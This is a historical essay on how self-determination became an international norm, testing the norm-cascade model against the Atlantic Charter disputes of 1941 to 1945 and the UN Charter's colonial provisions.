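# How self-determination became an international norm, from the Atlantic Charter to UN Resolution 1514, and whether the norm ended empire

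## The end of colonial rule and the norm-cascade explanation

Self-determination is the claim that a people may decide its own political status, including independence. In 1941 the idea had little effect in most of Africa, southern Asia, the Caribbean and the Pacific, where European states, Japan and the United States ruled territories as colonies. By the mid-1970s nearly all of those territories had become independent states, and almost no government would openly defend colonial rule. Historians still disagree about how much of this change, called decolonization, came from a shift in what governments thought proper and how much came from money, war and power.

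### Colonies and their disappearance

A colony was a territory that a distant state governed without giving the inhabitants control over that government. Some colonies were legally protectorates, where a local ruler often kept his throne while the foreign power ran defence and foreign affairs. Others were mandates, former German and Ottoman lands that the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, had assigned to victors of the First World War. Britain had by far the largest empire. France ruled in Southeast Asia, North and West Africa, the Caribbean and Polynesia; Belgium held the Congo; Portugal held Angola and Mozambique; and the Netherlands held what is now Indonesia (Jansen and Osterhammel, *Decolonization as Moment and Process*, 2017). The British "dominions" of Canada, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa had become sovereign in 1931 and do not count as colonies, although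 South Africa shut its black majority out of politics.

Jansen and Osterhammel estimate that about 644 million people lived in colonies, protectorates and other dependencies in 1938. The United Nations gives a figure of 750 million for 1945, almost a third of the world's population at the time, though the two counts may not cover the same territories. The UN now lists seventeen dependent territories, with fewer than 2 million inhabitants in total.

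Most decolonization happened within about thirty years. Thirty-two states founded the League in 1919 and fifty-one founded the UN in 1945, so the political map had changed rather little in a generation. But UN membership had reached eighty-two by 1957, and *The Battle for International Law* (Bernstorff and Dann 2019) counts 144 states by 1975. Measured by population instead of territories, a large part of the change came early, because India, by far the most populous colony, became independent in 1947.

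Colonial rule ended faster than British and French leaders expected. After 1945 they thought they could hand power to "trustworthy" local politicians over several decades, and according to Jansen and Osterhammel almost all colonial experts believed that rule in Africa would last. The process was not generally peaceful. The partition of India alone produced about 15 million refugees and expellees, and France fought long wars in Indochina (1946–54) and Algeria (1954–62). An explanation has to account for both the speed of the change and its breadth, since colonial rule ended in rich and poor colonies, violent and quiet ones, under half a dozen different colonial powers.

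Much of the argument over colonies took place at the United Nations, in the General Assembly and the Security Council. Every member state has one vote in the Assembly, where important questions need a two-thirds majority and nobody has a veto. The Council had eleven members at first and has had fifteen since the mid-1960s. Five are permanent (the United States, the Soviet Union and now Russia, China, Britain and France), and each of them can veto any decision of substance. All UN members have a legal duty to carry out the Council's decisions, which can include sanctions and the use of force. The Assembly can only make recommendations, except on the UN's budget and internal business. Its other resolutions record what a majority of states holds, and a government that ignores one does not break the law merely by doing so. Britain and France, the two largest colonial powers, therefore had a veto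 in the Council but only one ordinary vote each in the Assembly. Jansen and Osterhammel describe the change in world opinion as "legally binding" by 1960, when the Assembly adopted its declaration on colonial independence (Resolution 1514), but that overstates what an Assembly vote can do on its own. The question is then why recommendations would move an empire at all.

### How a norm spreads

Political scientists have a general model of how disapproval could come to matter without enforcement. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink 1998) builds this model mainly from the history of women's suffrage and the laws of war, and mentions decolonization only in passing. A norm in this model is a shared standard of proper behaviour for a given kind of actor, here states. Calling something a norm does not imply approval of it. Slavery and imperialism also rested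 on norms, since many people once thought them right or at least normal. Anyone who promotes a new norm therefore has to compete with an older one.

Nobody can observe a norm directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for the justifications that governments offer when they break one. The United States explained at some length why it had to keep landmines in Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink take this as evidence of an emerging norm against landmines, because without one the United States would have had nothing to justify. They also insist on measuring a norm separately from the behaviour it is meant to explain. For colonies, this means that the fall of the empires cannot be used as proof that the anticolonial norm was strong if the norm is also supposed to explain that fall.

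In their model a norm has a life cycle of three stages, with a threshold between the first two.

The cycle starts with norm entrepreneurs, people or groups who work to persuade others. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859 and went on to help found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to convince army commanders that captured medical staff were not spoils of war. Finnemore and Sikkink think it very hard to explain such people without empathy, altruism or plain belief in an idea. Entrepreneurs rename and dramatize an issue so that others see it differently, and sometimes they break the existing rules of decency on purpose, as the suffragettes did when they smashed windows and went on hunger strike. They also need an organizational platform. Some build their own, like the Red Cross, and others work through a standing body such as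 the UN, whose structure then affects which norms come out of it. (An assembly with one vote per state is a rather good platform for small states with a shared grievance.)

A norm reaches its tipping point once a critical mass of states has adopted it. Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively suggest that this rarely happens before about one-third of all states have adopted the norm. Sixty states, roughly a third of the total, backed a ban on landmines by May 1997, and 124 had joined the treaty by December. They also suggest that tipping depends on which states adopt the norm. A state is critical if the norm cannot achieve its aim without that state's support. France and Britain were critical to the landmine ban because they produced mines, whereas a country that neither made nor used them was not. Moral standing can also make a state critical, as it did for South Africa under Nelson Mandela. Support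 need not be unanimous, and the landmine norm spread even though the United States refused the treaty. Finnemore and Sikkink add that states usually have to write a new norm into treaties or the rules of organizations before it can tip, because a written rule settles what counts as a violation, but some norms tip without this.

The cascade begins after the threshold, when states adopt the norm quickly and largely because other states have done so. Finnemore and Sikkink call the mechanism socialization because they find "contagion" too passive a word. Governments, international organizations and campaigners press the remaining states through praise, censure and monitoring, sometimes backed by material rewards and penalties. Finnemore and Sikkink propose three motives for yielding to this pressure. The first is legitimation, since a government's reputation abroad affects how its own citizens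 judge it, and so its hold on power. The second is conformity, the wish to show that one belongs to the group. The third is esteem, the wish of leaders to be well regarded by others and to think well of themselves. The evidence for conformity and esteem comes largely from psychological research on individuals, which Finnemore and Sikkink admit is difficult to extend to states.

In the last stage, internalization, people stop arguing about the norm. Few now discuss whether women should vote. Professional training and habit keep the norm in place, and it becomes hard to detect because nobody bothers to defend it. Many norms never get this far. The temperance movement, for example, shared many activists with the suffrage campaign but did not reach a tipping point.

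Women's suffrage is the case with the best dates. The American campaign is usually dated from the Seneca Falls meeting of 1848, and an international association followed in 1904. By 1930 twenty states had given women the vote, about a third of the states that then existed. About forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. The rate rose from one new country every four years before the threshold to more than two a year after it, roughly a tenfold increase.

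A steepening curve is weak evidence by itself, since many processes that involve no sense of obligation produce one. Finnemore and Sikkink cite stronger evidence from a statistical analysis by Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan, which found that the causes changed as well. Before 1930 no country adopted women's suffrage without strong pressure from suffrage organizations at home, but afterwards countries adopted it without such pressure. The great powers did not impose it either, as New Zealand, Australia and Finland adopted it ten to twenty years before the United States and Britain.

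Finnemore and Sikkink do not explain why the tipping point came in 1930 or why it took a third of states. They acknowledge that scholars "have not yet provided a theoretical account for why norm tipping occurs" and have no criteria for predicting where or when it will. The one-third rule describes cases in which a cascade did take place, and any adoption curve with a bend will have some number of adopters at that point.

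Applying the model to colonial rule raises two further difficulties. First, a state that adopts women's suffrage changes its own law, whereas a state without colonies could denounce colonial rule while giving up almost nothing. By the model's criterion, the critical states were the colonial powers, and there were only a handful of them. Second, each colony that became independent added a new state with every reason to support the norm. The anticolonial share of UN members could therefore pass a third, and then a half, without any existing government changing its position. A count of votes that doesn't separate new members from old ones will show a cascade whether or not one occurred.

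### Three normative accounts of decolonization

Several scholars have argued that a change in moral standards brought down the empires, but they disagree about when the decisive change happened and who made it.

The longest account is Neta Crawford's *Argument and Change in World Politics* (2002), which starts from the observation that even rulers who use force give reasons for it. Coercing people over long periods is very expensive, so people in politics often have to convince others. In Crawford's analysis, a practical argument has a premise that names something good, a premise about how the world works, and a conclusion about what to do. Critics can attack any of these, the step from the premises to the conclusion, or the feasibility of what is proposed, or they can propose a different comparison. A defender of empire might argue that the welfare of backward peoples is a good, that foreign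 rule advances it, and that foreign rule should therefore continue. A critic could accept the first premise and produce evidence of forced labour against the second, or could ask who had decided that these peoples were backward.

Crawford treats ethical arguments as a special case, in which the speaker claims that an action is right and that others ought to do it too, and tries to persuade them without compelling them. She traces such arguments across five centuries, from the Spanish conquest of the Americas to the struggle over Southern Africa, and concludes that they explain decolonization, while power politics and economics do not. Seventy territories became independent between 1945 and 1979, but Crawford dates the groundwork to between 1750 and the 1930s. This would help explain why empire had become so hard to justify by 1945. But a change of belief that took nearly two centuries cannot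 by itself explain why so many colonies became independent around 1960 and not around 1930.

In *Quasi-States* (1990) and *The Weight of Ideas in Decolonization* (1993), Robert Jackson dates the change much later. Reus-Smit's *Human Rights and the Social Construction of Sovereignty* (2001) summarizes his argument. Until the late 1950s, a territory had to show that it could govern itself and provide for its citizens, by standards Europeans set, before other states would recognize it. Jackson calls this capacity empirical sovereignty. Colonies then acquired a right to independence whatever their capacity, and Jackson calls the resulting status juridical sovereignty. On this view, territories with few trained officials and little revenue could become states within a few years because other states no longer required proof that they could govern. Jackson adds that international human rights law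 developed in reaction, to restrain the weak and sometimes brutal governments recognized under the new rule.

Reus-Smit accepts the part about speed but rejects the part about human rights. He objects that Jackson describes a change in the rules of statehood without explaining it. He also argues that the main human rights texts can hardly have been a response to the great wave of independence, because states negotiated them before or during it. Newly independent states did much of the negotiating. In 1951 India and Lebanon argued that civil and political rights should come ahead of economic ones, and leading developing countries wanted individuals to be able to petition the UN directly, which Britain and the United States opposed.

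In his view, self-determination gained acceptance through grafting, which means attaching a new norm to one that the audience already holds. At Versailles in 1919, self-determination had meant the rights of ethnically defined nations. Nazism had made that idea frightening, and it did not fit most colonies, since their populations were ethnically mixed. Linking self-determination to human rights avoided these problems. In 1950 Afghanistan and Saudi Arabia got the Assembly to ask for a study of self-determination as part of the work on human rights treaties. The next year a group of thirteen or more states, among them Egypt, India, Indonesia and the Philippines, argued that no basic human right was secure without it. By December 1952 the Assembly was calling self-determination a "prerequisite" of all fundamental rights. If every individual already has rights, and independence is the condition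 for enjoying them, it makes no sense to tell a colony to wait until it is more advanced.

The argument is clever, and the documents show states making it, but not that it influenced anyone in London or Paris. The two human rights covenants, which open with the right to self-determination, date from 1966 and came into force ten years later, by which time most colonies were already independent. If linking self-determination to human rights had an effect before then, it must have come through the debates and resolutions of the 1950s.

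Historians also dispute the role of human rights. Burke, Duranti and Moses, in *Human Rights, Empire, and After*, describe a revisionist school, whose most influential writer is Samuel Moyn, which holds that human rights "broke through" only in the 1970s, mostly in the West, as hopes in national liberation faded. Some in this school hold that the campaign for self-determination had pushed human rights aside. Burke and colleagues disagree and report that anticolonial movements often used the language of human rights. But they think this language appealed because it was versatile rather than precise, and they find that the same people also invoked national rights, treaty rights and indigenous rights. This partly supports Reus-Smit, since human rights seem to have been one of several grounds on which people claimed self-determination.

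Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms spread more easily when successful and admired states hold them, and almost all the early leaders on suffrage were Western. But in the debates that Reus-Smit describes, Asian and Middle Eastern states were pressing a claim on the world's most prominent powers. *Decolonisation and the Erosion of the Imperial Idea* also warns against treating the end of empire as the spread of European ideas, and stresses what anti-imperial actors did themselves.

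Scholars disagree about whether weak states can win such contests. Stephen Krasner has argued that there are many conflicting international norms and that powerful governments can pick whichever suits them. Reus-Smit's *Protean Power and Revolutions in Rights* draws the opposite conclusion from the same premise. Because nobody can fix what a general right covers, or who counts as a person entitled to it, a weak but inventive party can extend it in ways its sponsors never intended. Both outcomes seem possible in principle, so which one occurred in the colonies has to be settled from the historical record.

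### The rival explanations

Four other explanations do not depend on a change in moral standards. The first is that war-damaged European states with new welfare programmes to pay for could no longer afford their colonies. The second is that nationalist movements made the colonies too costly or too dangerous to hold. The third is that the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, which both professed to oppose colonialism, left little room for European empires. The fourth is that colonial rule depended on local elites as intermediaries, and ended when they withdrew their cooperation or when the departing power found successors who would protect its trade and bases.

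Reus-Smit, largely following Jackson, answers the first three. He quotes the historian John Darwin, who thinks the economic damage of the Second World War probably increased British interest in parts of the empire. Nationalist movements were strong in some colonies and feeble in others, yet the whole colonial system ended. The historian R. F. Holland doubts that Europe ever lost power relative to a place like Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso), however much it lost relative to Washington or Moscow. The Americans toned down their anticolonialism once the Cold War had begun, and Reus-Smit adds in the later work that Washington eventually sided with the imperial powers against any right to self-determination.

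These replies work well against the view that a single material cause ended every empire, but less well against a combination of causes. Jansen and Osterhammel note that historians usually combine the explanations differently from case to case. A government could, for example, leave one colony because of a war and the next because the first had become independent. The 2001 article also does not answer the elite-bargain explanation, which accounts better than the others for colonies where there was no fighting.

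The explanations also overlap. In the version of the cost argument that Jansen and Osterhammel call the "unburdening model", a colonial power leaves because its overseas positions have become expensive, risky and damaging to its international reputation. The damage to its reputation comes from the norm against colonial rule, so this version already includes the norm's influence. That is consistent with Finnemore and Sikkink's view that states can follow norms and calculate their interests at the same time. It is probably more useful to ask the narrower question of whether disapproval led colonial powers to decisions they would not have made on the basis of money, force and alliances alone.

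### What a cascade should look like in the record

The life-cycle model has four testable implications for decolonization. None is conclusive alone, and each distinguishes the model from some rival explanations better than from others.

If a norm cascade ended colonial rule, support for the norm should have come before most colonies became independent. The order fits if, before the rush to independence began, at least a third of states, including some colonial powers, had accepted that colonial rule must end. If the votes came only as former colonies joined the UN, the norm may have been a product of decolonization. A fair test would track whether states already independent in 1945 changed their positions. It would also need to define adoption, because endorsing the principle of self-determination, voting for immediate independence and giving up a colony are very different acts, and the date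 of adoption depends heavily on which one is counted.

If the norm-cascade explanation is right, colonies should also have increasingly become independent without strong local pressure, which would parallel the suffrage finding for the years after 1930. This pattern would count heavily against the nationalist explanation, under which the colonies with the strongest movements should leave first and those with none should stay. It would count much less against the cost explanation, since a government trying to save money might well give up a poor and quiet colony. A government might also leave early because it expected trouble later, and that would look like independence without pressure.

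Cabinet papers and diplomatic cables, which record what officials said to each other, also help test the norm-cascade model. They are better evidence than public speeches, which prove little because ministers had every reason to present a retreat as a matter of principle. If the model holds, these records should show governments worrying about censure, isolation and their reputation, and treating these worries as reasons to move faster than they otherwise would have. If the rival explanations hold, the records should be about budgets, troops, bases and reliable successors. The superpower explanation makes this evidence hard to interpret, because an official who worried about opinion in Asia may have been thinking only of the contest with Moscow.

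Finally, once a cascade is under way, governments that opposed the norm should start to give in even where their material position has not changed, and should begin to justify themselves in its terms while they still resist. The model allows for exceptions, so a single stubborn state would not refute it. How that state's resistance ended matters more. Portugal's was the last of the European overseas empires to dissolve, and a Portuguese government that gave way because it could no longer bear the criticism would be much stronger evidence for a cascade than one that lost its colonies because it ran out of soldiers or fell from power at home.

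## Wartime documents: the Atlantic Charter and its readers in the colonies

The Atlantic Charter was a list of eight war aims that US President Franklin Roosevelt and British Prime Minister Winston Churchill published on 14 August 1941 after a secret meeting off Newfoundland. It was a joint press statement that neither legislature ratified, but during the war politicians in Burma, Nigeria, South Africa and Algeria used it against the governments that ruled them. British ministers were still answering questions about its third point in 1945. The dispute is a useful early test of the norm-cascade explanation because historians can compare what British officials wrote to each other with what they told the public.

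### How the third point came to be written

The declaration was Roosevelt's idea. In a secret memorandum for the War Cabinet on 20 August, Churchill (1941) reported that he had given the president a British outline on 10 August. In it, the two countries respected the right of all peoples to choose their form of government, and were "only concerned to defend" freedom of speech and thought, without which the choice would be illusory. The outline contained nothing about restoring self-government.

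Roosevelt's revised draft of the next morning dropped the mention of free speech and added a wish to see self-government "restored" to those who had lost it by force. The final text of 12 August has "sovereign rights and self-government", so someone added "sovereign rights" during the last day. Reeves, in *‘Free and Equal Partners in Your Commonwealth’*, an archival study of how two colonial politicians used the Charter, credits Churchill with the restoration clause. The drafts in the War Cabinet memorandum suggest the clause came from the American side, though a British official may have proposed the phrase in conversation.

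Nobody seems to have argued about the phrase "all peoples", whoever wrote it. Churchill let it stand, although he went through the text looking for threats to the empire's tariffs. He told the Cabinet that the chief difficulties were points four and seven. Point four promised equal access to trade, and he refused the words "without discrimination" because they threatened the Ottawa agreements, which favoured trade within the British Empire. He got "due respect for their existing obligations" instead. Point seven dealt with disarming aggressors, and Churchill wanted it to mention a permanent system of security after the war.

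Sumner Welles, the American under secretary of state, also treated trade and security as the open questions in his *Memorandum of Conversation by Under Secretary of State Welles, 11 Aug 1941*. Roosevelt had said that nothing could be more futile than reviving a body like the League of Nations Assembly. Welles replied that if Britain and the United States were going to police the world, the smaller powers should have an assembly as a "safety valve", where they "could make their complaints known". Roosevelt said he agreed, but thought that no such body could exercise the League's powers during the transition after the war. Welles was thinking of an assembly for small states, in which colonies would have had no seat.

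### "All peoples" and "restored"

In the published third point, the two governments "respect the right of all peoples to choose the form of government" they live under and "wish to see sovereign rights and self-government restored" to those "forcibly deprived of them". Both verbs are weak, since a government can respect a right without promising to bring it about, and can wish for something without setting a deadline for it.

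"All peoples", on any ordinary reading, includes Nigerians and Burmese. A reader who emphasizes those words will take the clause about restoration as applying a general right to the most urgent cases, the countries Germany had just overrun. But a reader who emphasizes "restored" will think the whole sentence is about peoples like the Norwegians or the Poles, who had recently had a state and lost it. On that reading, a colony that other states had never recognized has nothing to get back. The sixth point slightly supports the narrower reading, since it anticipates the destruction of "Nazi tyranny". In the *Message of President Roosevelt to the Congress, August 21, 1941*, the president wrote about Nazi domination of conquered nations and did not mention colonies.

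The narrower reading has a gap, however, because the Charter sets no limit on how long ago the force was used. Britain conquered the kingdom of Burma in the 1880s. If that conquest counts as well as those of 1940, "restored" gives Burma a claim to full sovereignty, whereas "all peoples" gives it only a choice of government. The word that appeared to exclude colonies could therefore support the more radical demand, and the Burmese premier made this argument in print within three months of the Charter.

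### The dispute over its scope, 1941 to 1945

Clement Attlee, Churchill's deputy, read the Charter out on the radio on 14 August and spoke to the West African Students' Union in London the next day. New Zealand's Evening Post, in *Covers All Races* (1941), reported him as saying that the Charter's principles applied to all peoples, "Asiatic, African, everyone". *The Times*, which Reeves quotes, reported more guarded wording, that the principles "will apply, I believe," to all the peoples of the world. Attlee also looked forward to ever-increasing self-government in Africa, which fell well short of independence. Leo Amery, the minister for India and Burma, had already predicted in his diary that Britain would "pay dearly" for such "fluffy flapdoodle".

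Churchill gave the House of Commons his own interpretation of the Charter on 9 September. According to Hansard, the official record of debates, he began by saying that neither party to an agreed statement should put "special or strained interpretations" on it without consulting the other. He then said that he and Roosevelt "had in mind, primarily," the restoration of the European nations under Nazi rule, and that this was "quite a separate problem" from the gradual growth of self-government under the British Crown. He added that Britain's existing declarations on India, Burma and the colonies were complete in themselves and entirely in harmony with the Charter.

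People at the time and since have usually summarized this as a statement that the Charter applied only to Europe. That is close to what Churchill meant, but "primarily" does not rule out other places, and his last remark, that colonial policy complied with the Charter, was unnecessary if the Charter had nothing to do with colonies. Finnemore and Sikkink would look for this sort of justification as a trace of a norm. One polite sentence in wartime is weak evidence, though, and Churchill may only have wanted to avoid offending Washington. In the same speech he promised that Syria, then under French mandate, would regain its "independent sovereign rights", but he did not cite the Charter for that, and he expected France to keep a privileged position there. The Spectator (1941) endorsed his clarification that the Charter did not alter imperial policy.

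Several MPs kept pressing the government about the colonies. On 22 October, Reginald Sorensen asked for an assurance that the Charter's third point would be fully carried out for "Native colonial peoples". George Hall, the colonial under-secretary, referred him to Churchill's statement of 9 September and said he had "nothing to add" (Hansard, 22 October 1941). In November, John McGovern moved an amendment calling for immediate self-government in the colonies, but admitted that he spoke for a very small minority of the House (Hansard, November 1941). On 17 December, Sorensen asked the government to promise that it would recognize no fundamental distinction between the rights of white and coloured peoples. Hall again cited Churchill's statement and would not answer the part about race, even when Sorensen repeated it (Hansard, 17 December 1941).

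The *West African Pilot*, a Lagos daily edited by Nnamdi Azikiwe, asked Churchill in a telegram dated 15 November 1941 whether the Charter applied to the "coloured races" of the colonial empire. It sent the telegram through the governor of Nigeria. The Colonial Office never replied, and Azikiwe printed the telegram across his front page. The Churchill Archives Centre holds the telegram.

At the start of January 1942, twenty-six governments at war with Germany, Italy or Japan signed the Declaration by United Nations, the first official use of that name. The Office of the Historian's *List of Papers* describes the original draft as a pledge "on the basis of the Atlantic Charter", and the signatories subscribed to the Charter's principles. Several of them ruled colonies. The twenty-six signatures are not adoptions of the anticolonial norm in any useful sense, because the meaning of the sentence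 these governments endorsed was in dispute, and Britain signed while denying that it bound Britain to anything new. Twenty-six was probably more than a third of the independent states of the time, so a crude count of signatures would put the norm at its tipping point before any of those colonies was free.

Roosevelt came closest to settling the Charter's scope in a radio talk on 23 February 1942, when he said that it applied "to the whole world". Reeves reads the talk as a response to anticolonial agitation within the United States, and finds that Roosevelt did not press Britain to act on it. The American armed forces wanted to keep Pacific islands taken from Japan, and Roosevelt needed British and Soviet cooperation. By December 1944 he was describing the Charter as an objective that might take centuries to reach.

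Churchill's retreat prompted a last exchange in the Commons. Rhys Davies asked whether Americans understood the Charter differently from Churchill, under whose interpretation it "does not apply to one-half the human race". Churchill answered that the extension of self-government in the empire was already achieving the Charter's purposes. When another member asked which parts were valid immediately, he called the Charter a standard of aims and, according to Hansard, added, "It is not a law." This was legally correct. Between 1941 and 1945, he had moved from calling colonial self-government a separate problem to presenting it as an example of the Charter at work, though he insisted that his position had not changed.

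### U Saw and Nnamdi Azikiwe in London

Reeves follows two men who raised the Charter in London in person. U Saw had been premier of Burma since 1940, under a constitution that let Burmese politicians hold office while the British governor kept wide powers. In August 1940 he had helped extract a declaration that Britain would use its "best endeavours" to bring Burma to dominion status, the self-governing status of Canada and Australia. He wanted a firm guarantee of dominion status after the war, and on 29 July 1941, two weeks before the Charter existed, he first proposed a trip to London. On 16 August he gave the governor a statement calling the Charter "a charter of liberties for all peoples of the World".

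Churchill received Saw on 18 October and refused. He said that liberal ideas would prevail along the Charter's lines once Britain had won, but that the Charter was a "unilateral declaration" that the British government was free to interpret. Saw left with a letter from Amery repeating the 1940 promise to discuss Burma's problems after the war, which Amery described to colleagues as "quite non-committal". Saw then used the press to ask Britain to free the countries in its own empire before those under Hitler. In a pamphlet for MPs, he argued that the Charter entitled Burma to be restored as an independent kingdom, but offered to settle for dominion status.

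British officials took the publicity seriously. The Foreign Office warned its Washington embassy that Saw was "skilled (not to say unscrupulous) in the art of propaganda", and London asked Roosevelt to repeat Churchill's interpretation when Saw visited him. Roosevelt rebuffed Saw, and the State Department later recommended not answering his follow-up telegram. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor prevented Saw from going home across the Pacific, and on the way back he visited the Japanese consul in Lisbon. The British had intelligence that he planned to form a government with Japanese help, so they arrested him in Palestine and held him in Uganda until 1946.

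Reeves thinks the refusal in London must have contributed to this alleged change of sides. It may have, but Saw had visited Japan in 1935 and had reportedly taken Japanese money before he became premier, and Japan was now winning. When he returned to Burma, a younger nationalist, Aung San, led a movement that wanted much more than dominion status. Saw had Aung San murdered in July 1947. Burma became independent the next January and stayed out of the Commonwealth. Reeves suggests that a concession in 1941 might have kept Burma in and might even have made Japan's invasion harder, though neither suggestion can be tested.

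Azikiwe came to London in August 1943, when Britain was in less danger and had begun to plan for the colonies after the war. The British Council had invited eight West African editors on a tour meant partly to show them the achievements of British local government. Azikiwe brought a memorandum, *The Atlantic Charter and British West Africa*, compiled from his earlier editorials. It based its claims on the Charter's third point and asked for internal self-government within ten years and complete self-government within fifteen. Six of the editors signed it, one of them with nineteen reservations, and two refused. Azikiwe released the memorandum at about the same time as the official escorting the party reported that the editors' "aggressiveness" about self-government had disappeared.

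The Colonial Office did not reply to the memorandum. One official dismissed it as "clap-trap", while another accepted that it represented the general aspirations of educated Africans. By October the colonial secretary, Oliver Stanley, regarded Azikiwe as "the biggest danger of the lot". A few weeks before the tour, Stanley had explicitly committed Britain to eventual self-government in the colonies, which surprised his own staff. Their surprise suggests that the earlier declarations were not as complete as Churchill had told the Commons. Azikiwe led a new party in 1944 and later became the first president of independent Nigeria.

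His fifteen-year timetable would have ended in 1958. The Gold Coast became independent in 1957, Nigeria in 1960, Sierra Leone in 1961 and the Gambia in 1965, so it was a fairly good forecast. The papers Reeves cites do not show that any official adopted the timetable.

### Padmore, the African National Congress and Algeria

George Padmore, a Trinidadian journalist and organizer in London, thought the episode had exposed British intentions. In a January 1942 article, he described "tremendous enthusiasm" in the colonies after Attlee's speech and equally strong resentment after Churchill's (Padmore, 1942). He concluded that the war was a quarrel between imperialists over who should own the colonies, and that only a social revolution could free the colonies. He also argued that Britain might have saved Malaya from Japan by offering the Charter to Malaya's people, but that this would have meant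 returning their land.

Padmore's figures for enthusiasm are weak evidence, since he wrote as a campaigner and had no way of measuring the feelings of what he put at 500 million people. His later conduct is more informative. By early 1942 he had decided that the British government did not mean what it had signed, but he went on promoting claims based on its signature. In 1943 he helped Azikiwe distribute the memorandum. His *History of the Pan-African Congress* (1947) included the resolutions of the 1945 congress in Manchester, which demanded that Britain put the principles of the Charter "into practice at once" in East Africa.

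*Africans' Claims in South Africa* (1943), published by the African National Congress, the country's main black political organization, went through the Charter point by point and added a bill of rights. Its drafting committee complained that the Charter used "nations", "states", "peoples" and "men" loosely, and decided to read all four as including Africans. The committee also held the allies to the 1942 Declaration's phrase "own lands as well as other lands", although that phrase refers to human rights and justice, not self-government. On the Charter's third point, the right to choose a government, it called Africa the "acid test". It said that Africans should have sovereign rights and governments of their own choosing where possible, and full citizenship and a direct part in government in countries with an entrenched white minority, such as South Africa. Because South Africa was already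 a sovereign state, the committee interpreted the right to choose a government there as a right to equality within the existing state.

In the preface, the organization's president, A. B. Xuma, conceded that the Charter's language was vague and did not really fit. He wrote that the Congress had adopted it as "the most dynamic way" of getting the attention of the government, whose prime minister, Jan Smuts, had endorsed the Charter more than once. Xuma added that African leaders were "not so foolish" as to expect the government to grant their claims simply because they asked.

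The connection to the Charter is looser in Algeria. American troops landed there in November 1942, and on 7 January 1943 the newspaper *L'Echo d'Alger* printed a summary of the Charter's eight points. Ferhat Abbas, a pharmacist and elected councillor, then drafted the *Manifesto of the Algerian People* with other Muslim leaders, who handed it to the French governor general on 31 March. *La colonisation française en Algérie vue par les colonisés* describes it as a minimum programme that the different currents of Muslim opinion could share. The text reprinted by CERMTRI, a French archive, bases its demands on Roosevelt's assurance, given on behalf of the Allies, that the new world would respect the rights of all peoples, small and great. The passage does not name the Charter.

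Ruedy's *Manifesto of the Algerian Muslim People* treats the manifesto as part of a shift from seeking assimilation, which meant equal rights as French citizens, towards seeking separation from France. History Today's *The Atlantic Charter and the End of the French Empire* goes much further and claims that the Charter "set out the terms for the decolonisation of French North Africa". This is hard to accept for Algeria, which became independent in 1962 after nearly eight years of war with France, whose government had not written the Charter.

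### Inspiration or an opening

Reeves argues that nationalist movements in Asia and Africa were already at work and "needed only the hint of a political opening". He rejects the view that the Charter inspired colonial peoples to demand self-government, along with the parallel to 1919, when, on one well-known account, Woodrow Wilson's speeches set off such movements.

The dates support Reeves's view of the leaders. Saw wanted dominion status and a trip to London both before and after the Charter appeared, although it changed how he argued for them. Azikiwe had got into trouble with the British in the 1930s over what his Gold Coast newspaper printed, and he needed a new platform after breaking with the Nigerian Youth Movement in February 1941. Nagy traces the Algerian leader Abbas's change of mind to the 1930s and denies that it was a sudden revelation. Saw and Azikiwe resemble norm entrepreneurs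 in their methods, but both were also advancing their own careers, which fits poorly with the empathy and altruism that Finnemore and Sikkink stress.

Reeves, however, chose two established politicians, the kind of people least likely to owe their views to a document published in 1941. His method would miss a student or clerk who first took an interest in politics after hearing Attlee. There are hints of such an audience. At a mass meeting in Rangoon on 21 September 1941, the crowd kept a minute's silence in disappointment that the Atlantic meeting had not considered Burma. In April 1942 the students Attlee had addressed called for immediate internal self-government in West Africa and full self-government within five years of the end of the war, a faster timetable than Azikiwe's. The Charter may well have raised the expectations of people like these while serving their leaders mainly as a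 tool. The claim about the leaders is safer because the sources on them are much better.

Neither reading shows that a colony became free any sooner. The private papers do show officials worrying about embarrassment, especially in the United States, which is one thing the norm-cascade explanation predicts. In 1941 and 1943 that worry led them to brief Roosevelt, ignore letters and repeat old promises. British terms for Burma improved only after a Japanese occupation and the rise of a movement that Britain could not easily control. Stanley's declaration of 1943 is a possible exception, but Reeves's evidence does not connect it to the Charter.

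The British government could also easily refuse appeals to the Atlantic Charter. A colonial politician who thought that Churchill had misread it had no body to appeal to, and could only hope that a newspaper would print his complaint or that a friendly MP would ask a question in Parliament. The UN Charter of 1945 included self-determination in cautious terms, but it also created a General Assembly in which governments without colonies could question those that had them.

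## The UN Charter and its oversight of colonies, 1945 to 1959

In June 1945, fifty governments signed the UN Charter at San Francisco. It created two very unequal kinds of oversight for colonies. A few former League of Nations mandates became trust territories, whose inhabitants could petition the UN and receive visits from its missions. For all other colonies, the administering powers (the UN's name for states that govern dependent territories) promised to do little more than send the UN statistics. By 1959 the General Assembly had expanded both kinds of oversight well beyond what Britain, France and Belgium thought they had agreed to.

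### What the colonial powers accepted

The Charter mentions self-determination twice, each time in a clause about something else. Article 1(2) includes friendly relations between countries among the UN's purposes and bases them on the "equal rights and self-determination of peoples". Article 55 repeats the phrase to introduce a list of economic and social aims. The Charter does not define a people or provide a procedure for claiming the right, so a government could read both passages as a rule that existing states should not interfere in each other's affairs.

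The UN Charter's detailed promises about colonies are in Articles 73 and 76, and the important difference is that only Article 76 mentions independence. Under Article 73, which applies to colonies in general, the governing states accept "as a sacred trust" the duty to promote the inhabitants' well-being. They also undertake "to develop self-government", at a pace that depends on each territory's "varying stages of advancement". Article 76 applies only to trust territories and sets the goal of "self-government or independence", depending on local circumstances and the people's freely expressed wishes.

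Delegates at San Francisco openly disputed whether the Charter should make independence a goal for dependent peoples generally. China, with Soviet support, wanted it to. Britain and France refused, and the American delegate Harold Stassen sided with them, arguing in part that self-government could lead to independence anyway. Under the compromise, the Charter mentioned independence only in the trusteeship chapter. The colonial powers gave up little, because a territory could come under trusteeship only by agreement. States could volunteer ordinary colonies for the system, but none ever did.

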